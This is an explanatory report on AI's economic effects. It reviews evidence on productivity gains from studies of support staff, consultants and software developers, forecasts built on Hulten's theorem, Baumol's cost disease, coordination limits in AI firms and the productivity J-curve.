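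Calling AI a "potential" general-purpose technology is appropriately cautious, because economists can apply the label most safely in hindsight and some technologies never live up to it. Bekar and colleagues point to hydrogen fuel cells, which have many of the right characteristics but have never become efficient enough for wide use. They also note that the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but did not become one at any definite moment. AI already has far more users than fuel cells ever had, so it is less likely to remain only a potential general-purpose technology, though how far it will go is uncertain.

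The tests also set no thresholds for how many firms must use a technology, how fast it must improve, or how many inventions must follow. Some scholars accept only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, while Bekar and colleagues include the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship. AI could therefore qualify under a broad reading of the tests but not a strict one.

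### Whether the concept is useful

Some historians doubt that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. Alexander Field, the best-known of them, questions whether steam, electricity and computers have enough in common to be explained by one theory. He argues that an invention with a single purpose, such as the cotton gin, can have a large effect on productivity, while one with many uses, such as the felt-tipped pen, can have almost none. He also says that theorists have misread the history. In his view, the critical invention for commercial electric power was the steam turbine, not the dynamo they usually cite.

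Bekar and colleagues reply that every theory groups unlike things together, as when economists call very different companies monopolies. To exclude the felt-tipped pen, they require that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes. They suggest that in an economy without electricity, a fast postal service could replace telephones, but nothing could replace the internet or the electron microscope.

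AI does poorly on that test so far. Only a quarter of American firms say they use it, and most of those could go back to writing their own letters and code, though more slowly, if language models stopped working. Exceptions such as coding agents and AI-written proofs are becoming more common. Bekar and colleagues expect general-purpose technologies to start out crude and narrow, so AI could still do well on the test later, but its poor result in 2026 is a reason not to treat the matter as settled.

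Bekar and colleagues' reply to Field also makes the label less useful as a forecast. Some economists define a general-purpose technology by its large effect on the whole economy, but Bekar and colleagues define it only by its technical characteristics, so that whether such technologies always cause growth remains an open question. The laser qualifies under their definition. Astronomers, surgeons and supermarkets all use it, but it fitted so easily into existing ways of working that it never caused an upheaval.

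AI could be a general-purpose technology and still barely change the growth rate. Baily and colleagues give one possible reason. Productivity growth in recent decades already includes the contribution of earlier digital technologies, among them older forms of machine learning, and that contribution may be fading. If it is, generative AI would have to add as much as those technologies did just to keep growth where it is.

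## What AI does to output in jobs and firms

Researchers measure how much more people produce with AI by comparing workers who have it with similar workers who don't, or the same people with and without it. The gains are often large on a single task but smaller when researchers measure a team's finished products, a firm's sales or a country's wages.

### Customer support and consulting

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support staff at a large software company as it introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the staff could edit or ignore. Staff who had the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour than those still waiting for it.

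Less skilled and less experienced staff gained the most, resolving about 30 per cent more problems. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as staff with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled staff became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant passed on the habits of the best staff, since the weaker staff began to write more like them. When the assistant broke down, people who had used it still did better than before they got it.

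People do not always learn more when they use AI. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes a randomised experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance, and then scored 50 per cent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 per cent for those without AI.

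The customer-support study appeared in a journal in 2025, but its first draft dates from April 2023, so the assistant ran on an OpenAI model at least that old. The result may not carry over to other firms either. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment on customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, in which AI improved the conversations but not how well staff resolved the underlying problems, and disrupted the work of the top performers.

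AI can improve or worsen performance depending on the task. Imas summarises a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that scored 40 per cent higher for quality. On tasks that did not suit it, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers.

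### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Early trials with programmers pointed to large gains in speed. In a 2023 experiment, people using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, wrote a simple web server 56 per cent faster. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) tested 96 Google engineers on a more complex task, and those with AI finished it about 21 per cent faster, though with a wide margin of error.

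Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) objected in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that a simple web server resembles much of a model's training text but little of what programmers do at work. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025.

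The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, though the size of the slowdown is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the experiment they still believed it had done so by 20 per cent. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, so they had misjudged AI in particular.

Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers wrote less code and searched less for information, but spent time prompting the model, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and they knew conventions that were not written down for the model to use. Becker and colleagues think this familiarity contributed to the slowdown, and that AI could still save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar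 code. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
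| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI now saves time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks in case the coin toss barred them from using AI.

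An experiment can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 4 hours each by hand and 3.8 hours with AI, and two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 72 hours to 34.4, a saving of 52 per cent. If the developer leaves the two long tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is 5 per cent.

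Other problems affect the tasks that developers did submit. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to manual work. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long each task had taken. METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but regards the data as only very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up.

A reanalysis suggests that the choice of tasks mattered. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent across the whole sample and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. The analysis can't measure the speed-up on tasks that nobody submitted.

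### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer had accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period the company moved from Cursor to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gained access to models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

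Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own output before adopting AI, and with that of colleagues in the same month whose use had not changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and the rest came as the developer used it more.

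Even the estimate of 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not adopted yet, give average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect, because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI.

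The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces to meet a target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Bug fixes rose more than other changes, and He and colleagues can't tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

Reviewing did not speed up in the same way. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality, but that figure would miss faults that take months to cause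 trouble.

Conditions at this company were unusually favourable to AI. It set no limit on what developers could spend on the tools, and spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer in nine months. Much of its code was also new. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, where the gain could be due to chance. The slowdown that METR found was also in old, large projects. He and colleagues recommend treating their results as an upper bound for the industry.

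### From lines of code to finished software

A pull request is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed software from the first lines of code to the version users can install. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

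The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, later agents edit code alongside the programmer, and the newest work alone on an assigned task. For a developer who adopted all three, output changed as follows:

| Stage | What it counts | Output (before AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Code written | 17.3 |
| Files | Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | Saved bundles of related changes | 2.8 |
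| Pull requests | Changes proposed to a shared project | 2.5 |
| Projects | Separate projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | Versions packaged for users | 1.3 |

Suppose a developer used to write 1,000 lines of code in ten commits for each release. In the time one release used to take, the developer now writes 17,300 lines in 28 commits and completes 1.3 releases. Each release now contains more than twice as many commits as before. Some of the extra code may improve the software in ways that a count of releases doesn't capture, and some may do the same job in more lines.

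Demirer and colleagues explain the narrowing by what economists call weak links. A person has to test, review and release the code, and extra code is worth little until someone does. They express this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means that the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, which is close to that extreme. If code (C) and human effort (H) carry equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity, output at the next stage is

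output = (½ × C^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and multiplying it by ten raises output to 1.26, which is the limit however much code is added. With ten times the code and twice the human effort, output rises to 2.5. Once code is plentiful, a team gains much more from extra reviewing and testing than from a faster code generator.

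The limit can move if AI takes over the later stages too. Releases rose by about 10 per cent with autocomplete alone and by 30 per cent with all three generations of tools, so better tools did lead to more finished software. The company studied by He and colleagues went further and let AI do much of the reviewing. Whether this works in the long run depends on how many faults the AI reviewers miss.

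For now, many teams seem stuck at the later stages. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports data from CircleCI, a service that automatically builds and tests software. Across 28 million runs, activity rose 59 per cent, but the median team's activity on the main version of its software fell 7 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number released has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. Some of the value could also be in software that companies build for their own use, which the marketplaces leave out.

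### What executives report

Researchers could run experiments on firms' sales and profits, but few have. Imas describes a trial that gave Kenyan small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. Over five months, the 640 owners saw no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15 per cent, and weaker ones did 8 to 10 per cent worse.

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked the executives in their survey what effect AI had had on sales per employee over the past three years, and 89 per cent said none. The average gain across all firms was 0.29 per cent. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

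These averages are less precise than they look. Executives chose among bands such as "less than 5 per cent", and the researchers counted a small gain as 2.5 per cent and a large one as 7.5 per cent. For the next three years, 25 per cent of firms expected a small gain and 12 per cent a large one:

0.25 × 2.5% + 0.12 × 7.5% ≈ 1.5%

Including the few firms that expected a loss lowers this to about 1.4 per cent. If most executives who expected a small gain meant 1 per cent, the average would be about 1.1 per cent.

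AI can raise productivity on tasks by 15 per cent and still have a near-zero effect on firms. American employees in a parallel survey used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If AI made them 15 per cent more productive during those hours, they would gain about 16 minutes, or 0.7 per cent of a 40-hour week. Few executives would notice a change that small among everything else that affects sales.

Another survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), covered nearly 750 corporate executives and found somewhat larger effects. According to Imas, the answers imply gains in 2025 of about 0.8 per cent in finance and high-skill services and 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives expected the gains to roughly double in 2026. But the gains they perceived were substantially larger than those the researchers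 could derive from revenue.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used official records instead of opinions about productivity. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots are especially likely to affect, such as accounting, journalism, programming and teaching. They linked the answers to monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, and compared how chatbot users and similar non-users had fared since the launch of ChatGPT.

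A Danish study found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, with confidence intervals that rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for people who reported large benefits. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire more or fewer people than others. Young workers in the affected occupations lost ground in Denmark, as they have in the United States, but the firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive the decline.

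Pay and hours are only indirect evidence about output. If AI made users 3 per cent more productive and employers passed on a third of the gain, pay would rise by 1 per cent, too little for Humlum and Vestergaard's study to detect. Hours need not fall either, since 85 per cent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard could not test output directly, because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022.

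They did find that about 8 per cent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output. The share was about 17 per cent where employers promoted AI. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other workers, but too few switched to raise the average.

### What distorts these results

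Most of these studies cover older AI. The Danish records end in 2024, and METR found a slowdown with models from early 2025. Agents had improved greatly by late 2026, so the older studies probably understate what current tools can do on a task. They provide less evidence on how much of a task gain reaches the customer, which also depends on reviewing, selling and the firm's other work.

People tend to overestimate the time AI saves them. The developers METR studied believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. In Denmark, 19 per cent of workers in the most supportive workplaces reported saving more than an hour a day, but nothing in their pay or hours confirms it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and O'Reilly reports that they put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times.

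METR asked about value because time saved can mislead even when people estimate it correctly. With AI, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive data display that would have taken two days by hand. This saves nearly two days, but the researcher would never have spent two days on it, so the display may be worth only a little more than the hour it took.

Companies also influence which results become public. A firm whose AI project failed has less reason to let economists examine its records, and the firm in He and colleagues' study was enthusiastic about AI from the start. Nobody knows how many disappointing trials companies have kept to themselves. METR did publish a disappointing result, a slowdown, and the Danish survey is less prone to this bias because its sample came from official registers.

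Workers' choices can bias a study in either direction. METR's volunteers held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most, which made AI seem less useful than it was. In ordinary work, people give AI the tasks it does well and may use it most when they are busiest, which makes it seem more useful than it is. A study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, which He and colleagues cite, found that engineers produced about 40 per cent more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. AI may have caused some of that increase, and some may have come from engineers turning to AI when they had a lot to finish.

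Assigning tasks at random removes the second problem, but only if people are willing to work without AI. METR has considered randomly assigning developers instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects that even more of those who depend on AI would decline to take part.

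## How forecasters get from time saved on tasks to economic growth

A study of programmers or call-centre staff measures the time saved on one kind of work. To forecast the effect of such savings on a whole economy, most economists use a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978.

### Hulten's theorem

Suppose a country spends 10 per cent of its income on bookkeeping, and a new program cuts the cost of bookkeeping by a fifth. The country now gets the same books with 2 per cent less of its total labour and capital, and it can use what it saves to produce something else. According to Hulten's theorem, a saving on a task raises total factor productivity by the size of the saving times the task's share of the economy:

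gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of GDP spent on the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Forecasters like the theorem because they can use it without knowing how the tasks fit together. It holds when markets work well, when doubling all inputs doubles output, and when the changes are small. The last two conditions may not hold for AI.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, splits both halves of the formula in two. The affected share is the share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI, times the share of those tasks on which AI would be profitable. The cost saving is the saving on labour, times labour's share of the cost. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs:

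affected tasks: 20% × 23% = 4.6%

average cost saving: 27% × 53.5% ≈ 14.4%

gain over ten years: 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year. The April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave a different upper limit, 0.71 per cent, because Acemoglu then used a labour share of 57 per cent.

The exposure figure comes from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of job tasks. The 23 per cent comes from a study that estimated how often American firms would find computer vision worth paying for at current prices. The 27 per cent is the average of the results of two experiments, on professional writing (40 per cent) and customer support (14 per cent).

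Forecasters often treat a rise in output per hour as an equal fall in cost, a mistake that is small for small gains but serious for large ones. Someone who does 14 per cent more work an hour costs about 12 per cent less per job. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts a productivity gain of 175.1 per cent into the formula, ignores profitability, and arrives at a 19.9 per cent gain over ten years. But no task can become more than 100 per cent cheaper. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much costs 64 per cent less per unit. Using that figure reduces the ten-year gain to 7 per cent, or to 1.7 per cent if only 23 per cent of the exposed tasks are profitable.

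### Why Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula and forecast a gain of 6.8 per cent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. The last column below starts from Acemoglu's forecast of 0.66 per cent and changes one input at a time:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
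| Share of those that are profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |

Exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap (measured in logarithms, because the inputs multiply), and profitability for another third.

The 60 per cent figure is also Aghion and Bunel's most questionable input. It comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require, while the two studies they cite that rated individual tasks found 18.5 and 19.9 per cent. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the figure is a share of tasks, and assume the share of GDP is similar. If exposure were 20 per cent and their other three inputs stayed the same, the gain would be 2.3 per cent over ten years, about a third of their forecast but still more than three times Acemoglu's.

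The case for a higher estimate is stronger on profitability. Keeping the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate at 23 per cent for a whole decade means assuming that AI will not get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel start from the same computer vision study but let computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, one estimate of the recent rate, which raises the profitable share to about 50 per cent within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80 per cent. The price of language models of a given ability has fallen much faster than that, though a firm also has to pay for fitting the model into its work.

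Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by combining the lowest and highest values they consider plausible for the formula's inputs. The range will stay wide until those inputs are known more precisely.

### The plateau inside the low forecast

Acemoglu bases his ten-year forecast on the AI of about 2023 and holds it fixed throughout. The exposure ratings cover tasks that a language model of that time could speed up, and the customer-support experiment used an assistant built on an even older model. His forecast therefore assumes that both capabilities and prices plateau. It is best read as an estimate of what the AI of 2023 would eventually have added to the economy.

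Aghion and Bunel relax only part of this assumption. They allow AI to become cheaper, but not to reach more tasks or save more on each.

Acemoglu also has an argument for a low figure that does not depend on a plateau. The early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, with results that are easy to check. He expects smaller savings on the many tasks that depend on context and have no objective measure of success for a model to learn from. The results of 2026 partly support him, since models have advanced fastest on tasks that can be checked automatically. But his argument predicts which tasks will improve slowly, and is not a reason to assume that the others will stay at their 2023 level.

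### The same formula with evidence from 2026

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, provide more recent inputs. They estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14 per cent of the economy's tasks, judging by what people used Claude for at work. From Census Bureau surveys, they put the share of those tasks' instances that AI actually performed at 10 per cent. For the saving they use 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, which means that the cost of a task falls by 26 to 36 per cent. Labour's share is 60 per cent. As an illustration:

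low: 14% × 10% × 0.30 × 60% ≈ 0.25%

high: 14% × 10% × 0.45 × 60% ≈ 0.38%

On these numbers, by mid-2026 AI had produced about half the gain Acemoglu forecast over ten years, while doing only 1.4 per cent of the economy's work. If firms used AI for a third of the affected work instead of a tenth, that share would rise to roughly his 4.6 per cent of tasks, even if the models did not improve.

The saving is the weakest of these inputs. Korinek and colleagues call it a scenario assumption informed by trials. Gains in trials often shrink before they reach a firm's finished output. Even so, the result is about the same size as the 0.29 per cent gain in sales per employee that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues, although that figure covers three years and measures labour productivity.

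Korinek and colleagues then set out three scenarios for 2030, to which they attach no probabilities:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those instances AI performs | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per instance (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Gain in GDP | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |

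GDP rises more than twice as much as total factor productivity because firms also buy more computers when software takes over tasks from people. A headline figure is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which of the two it describes.

### Forecasts that don't count tasks

Some forecasters don't use the formula. Aghion and Bunel's other method is to assume that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 to 3.1 per cent a year with electricity, and in the United States from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent with computers and the internet. The resulting forecast, that AI will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depends on the assumption that AI is comparable to electricity or the computer.

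Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College bases his estimate on how much firms have been investing in software, data and other intangible capital. According to MS2Discovery's *AI as an innovation*, he estimates that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. This method captures some of what firms build around AI, but it assumes that recent investment trends will continue.

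Many estimates fall between Acemoglu's and these. Conversable Economist's *How Much Will AI Increase Productivity* (2025) quotes OECD economists who expect AI to add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the United States.

### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's formula adds up savings on tasks that people already do. The first drug for a disease has no earlier cost to reduce, so the formula leaves it out until the drug is on sale and has a share of GDP. The formula also leaves out what people do with AI at home, most of which isn't counted in GDP.

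Faster research is a potentially larger omission. Aghion and Bunel argue that it can permanently raise the growth rate, but they leave it out of their estimates because they cannot say how large the effect is. They also point out that after millions of possible new materials are identified, somebody still has to test them.

Physical work of this kind limits the gains in some sciences more than in others. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors of how much output could rise if AI did all research work that requires no physical activity. The increase could be as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology.

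Even a large rise in research takes a long time to affect the economy. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, research spending in 2030 is about a third higher than it would have been without AI. If spending stayed that much higher, the stock of useful ideas would eventually be 10 per cent larger, but by 2030 it is only 0.6 per cent larger. New ideas build up slowly, and each one is harder to find than the last. Korinek and colleagues regard this as a lower bound because in their model better research does not lead to better AI, which people who expect AI to speed up its own development will consider the most important effect.

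### Tasks that stay slow

The formula also becomes inaccurate when savings are large, because it uses today's spending shares. If AI makes legal research nearly free, the country will soon spend very little on it, and further price cuts will add little to growth. Spending shifts to whatever AI has not made cheaper, such as court hearings. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) applies the idea to AI and names care, oversight and judgment among the activities that could remain important.

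How strong the effect is depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the same measure that Demirer and colleagues used for code and human effort. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which means that people mostly need the tasks together. Suppose AI lowers the cost of tasks that make up 20 per cent of spending, and the other 80 per cent stay as they are. If c is the new cost of the AI tasks as a fraction of the old, total output becomes

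output = 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × √c)²

| Cost of the AI tasks | Gain in output | Gain if their share of spending stayed at 20% | Actual share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 13% | 15% | 15% |
| One-tenth | 34% | 58% | 7% |
| One-hundredth | 49% | 151% | 2% |
| Free | 56% | Unlimited | 0% |

The simple formula is nearly right when costs halve, but it gives three times the true gain when they fall a hundredfold. AI cannot raise output by more than 56 per cent through that fifth of the work, however good it becomes at it. Further growth has to come from AI taking on tasks in the other 80 per cent, which is why the exposure figure matters so much in every forecast.

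The elasticity is uncertain, and Korinek and colleagues cite estimates both below and above one. If it is above one, people switch readily to whatever becomes cheaper, AI tasks take a growing share of spending, and the simple formula gives too low a figure.

Jones and Tonetti studied past automation and found an effect that works against cost disease. A firm replaces people with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. A forecast that assigns each task one fixed saving, as Acemoglu's does, misses this later gain. Whether the gain outweighs the shift of spending towards slowly improving tasks depends on how many tasks machines take over and how fast the machines improve.

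Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. The experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive, so more benchmark results would settle only a small part of their dispute.

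### Two thresholds: competence and coordination

Task-based forecasts also ignore how people and AI systems work together in firms. Hulten's theorem assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, so output is the same whether a thousand people work in one company or in a hundred. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, drops this assumption. Its model gives the same output as the standard task model when firm size doesn't matter, and very different results when it does.

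They distinguish competence, which is how well a worker or an AI system does individual tasks, from coordination, which is how well it works with others. In their main example, a firm with m workers has

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

L is the firm's competence and c is the average coordination of its members. The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims, which keeps growing as long as c is below 1. Output per worker is highest when the firm has

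m = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

workers. That is 6 workers when c is 0.75 and 174 when c is 0.99. Competence does not appear in this formula, so an AI that is better at every task makes firms more productive but no larger.

Once c exceeds 1, a bigger firm is always more productive than a smaller one, and only demand limits its size. Imas and colleagues therefore expect that when AI becomes better than every person at individual tasks, costs will fall and people will move to different work, but the structure of industry will stay much the same. When AI crosses the coordination threshold, they expect that a single firm made up almost entirely of AI can take over a large market.

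Jobs can also disappear gradually or all at once. In one of their examples, AI slowly becomes more competent, and a firm that employs both people and AI cuts its human specialists little by little until none are left. In another, AI becomes better at coordination, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when AI-only firms begin to undercut the human ones. This happens at a coordination level of about 0.85, before AI reaches the threshold of 1.

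The model could also explain why AI can beat most people on tests without replacing organisations. Take a coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer with the opposite scores. Imas and colleagues measure competence with the harmonic mean, which penalises weaknesses, so each scores 1.8 alone. Together they average 5 for each skill, so their competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 for both skills would be more competent than either person alone but less competent than the pair.

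Existing evidence suggests that AI is far below the coordination threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord that the output of a team of AI agents grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Ten agents would then produce three to five times as much as one, compared with at least ten times as much if they coordinated perfectly. The estimates leave out the value of getting the answer sooner, a main reason for using many agents. Noam Brown of OpenAI has attributed less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to agents working together, and the rest to what single agents can do over long periods.

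Imas and colleagues argue that weak coordination helps to explain why large gains in capability have changed the economy so little. The evidence fits, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, such as human reviewers who can't keep up with AI-written code or firms that have barely begun to use AI. To test their account, Imas and colleagues propose measuring how output grows with the number of copies of a model, with the computing power per copy held fixed. Most current benchmarks test one system at a time, so they could miss a small improvement in coordination that had large economic effects.

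The prediction of giant firms depends heavily on the equation, which Imas and colleagues call somewhat ad hoc. They present their results as scenarios rather than forecasts, and think regulation, competition between AI companies and limited computing capacity would probably stop any real firm from growing without limit.

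## Why economic gains may lag behind the technology

Most forecasts of how much AI could add to the economy don't specify when the gain would appear. American factories had electric motors for more than thirty years before their productivity rose sharply, and computers were also slow to raise productivity. Economists attribute such delays partly to the time firms take to reorganise around a new technology, and partly to statistics that miss much of what firms build while they reorganise.

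### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how assets missing from the accounts distort productivity figures. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology usually has to train staff, redesign procedures and reorganise departments. This work takes paid hours and produces something useful for years. Syverson compares it to putting up an office building, which the accounts would count as output. When employees spend the same hours redesigning the company, the accounts record their wages as an expense and usually no output. Measured productivity therefore falls during the reorganisation, even if employees produce as much value as before.

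The error reverses once the new procedures are in place and help the firm produce more, as a new machine would. The statistics count the extra output but not the asset that helped produce it, so they overstate the firm's productivity gains.

Suppose a firm's staff work 4,000 hours a week and make goods worth $400,000. For five years the firm moves a tenth of those hours into redesigning its work around AI, and assume the redesign is worth as much as the goods those hours would have produced. Then the staff return to their usual work and, with the new procedures, make goods worth $460,000 a week:

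| | Goods per week | Redesign per week | Measured output per hour | True output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $400,000 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| During the redesign | $360,000 | $40,000 | $90 | $100 |
| Afterwards | $460,000 | $0 | $115 | $115 |

During the redesign, measured output per hour is a tenth too low. When the redesign ends, it jumps by 28 per cent, although the true rise is 15 per cent.

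Total factor productivity figures overstate the gain for longer. At 50 working weeks a year, the firm has built $10 million worth of new procedures. If these earn 20 per cent a year, they account for $40,000 of the extra $60,000 a week. The other $20,000, or 5 per cent of the original output, is a gain that the added capital does not explain. Statistics that leave out the procedures would show a gain of 15 per cent.

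In a whole economy, some firms are always reorganising, so the size of this uncounted investment matters less than how fast it grows. If it stayed at 5 per cent of output for ever, the statistics would miss it every year and still get the growth rate right. But suppose it starts at 5 per cent of true output and grows by 10 per cent in a year in which everything else grows by 2 per cent:

true growth = 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%

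Measured growth is 2 per cent. When uncounted investment slows down again, the error in measured growth shrinks and then changes sign. Measured growth is therefore below true growth at first and above it later, which gives the curve its J shape.

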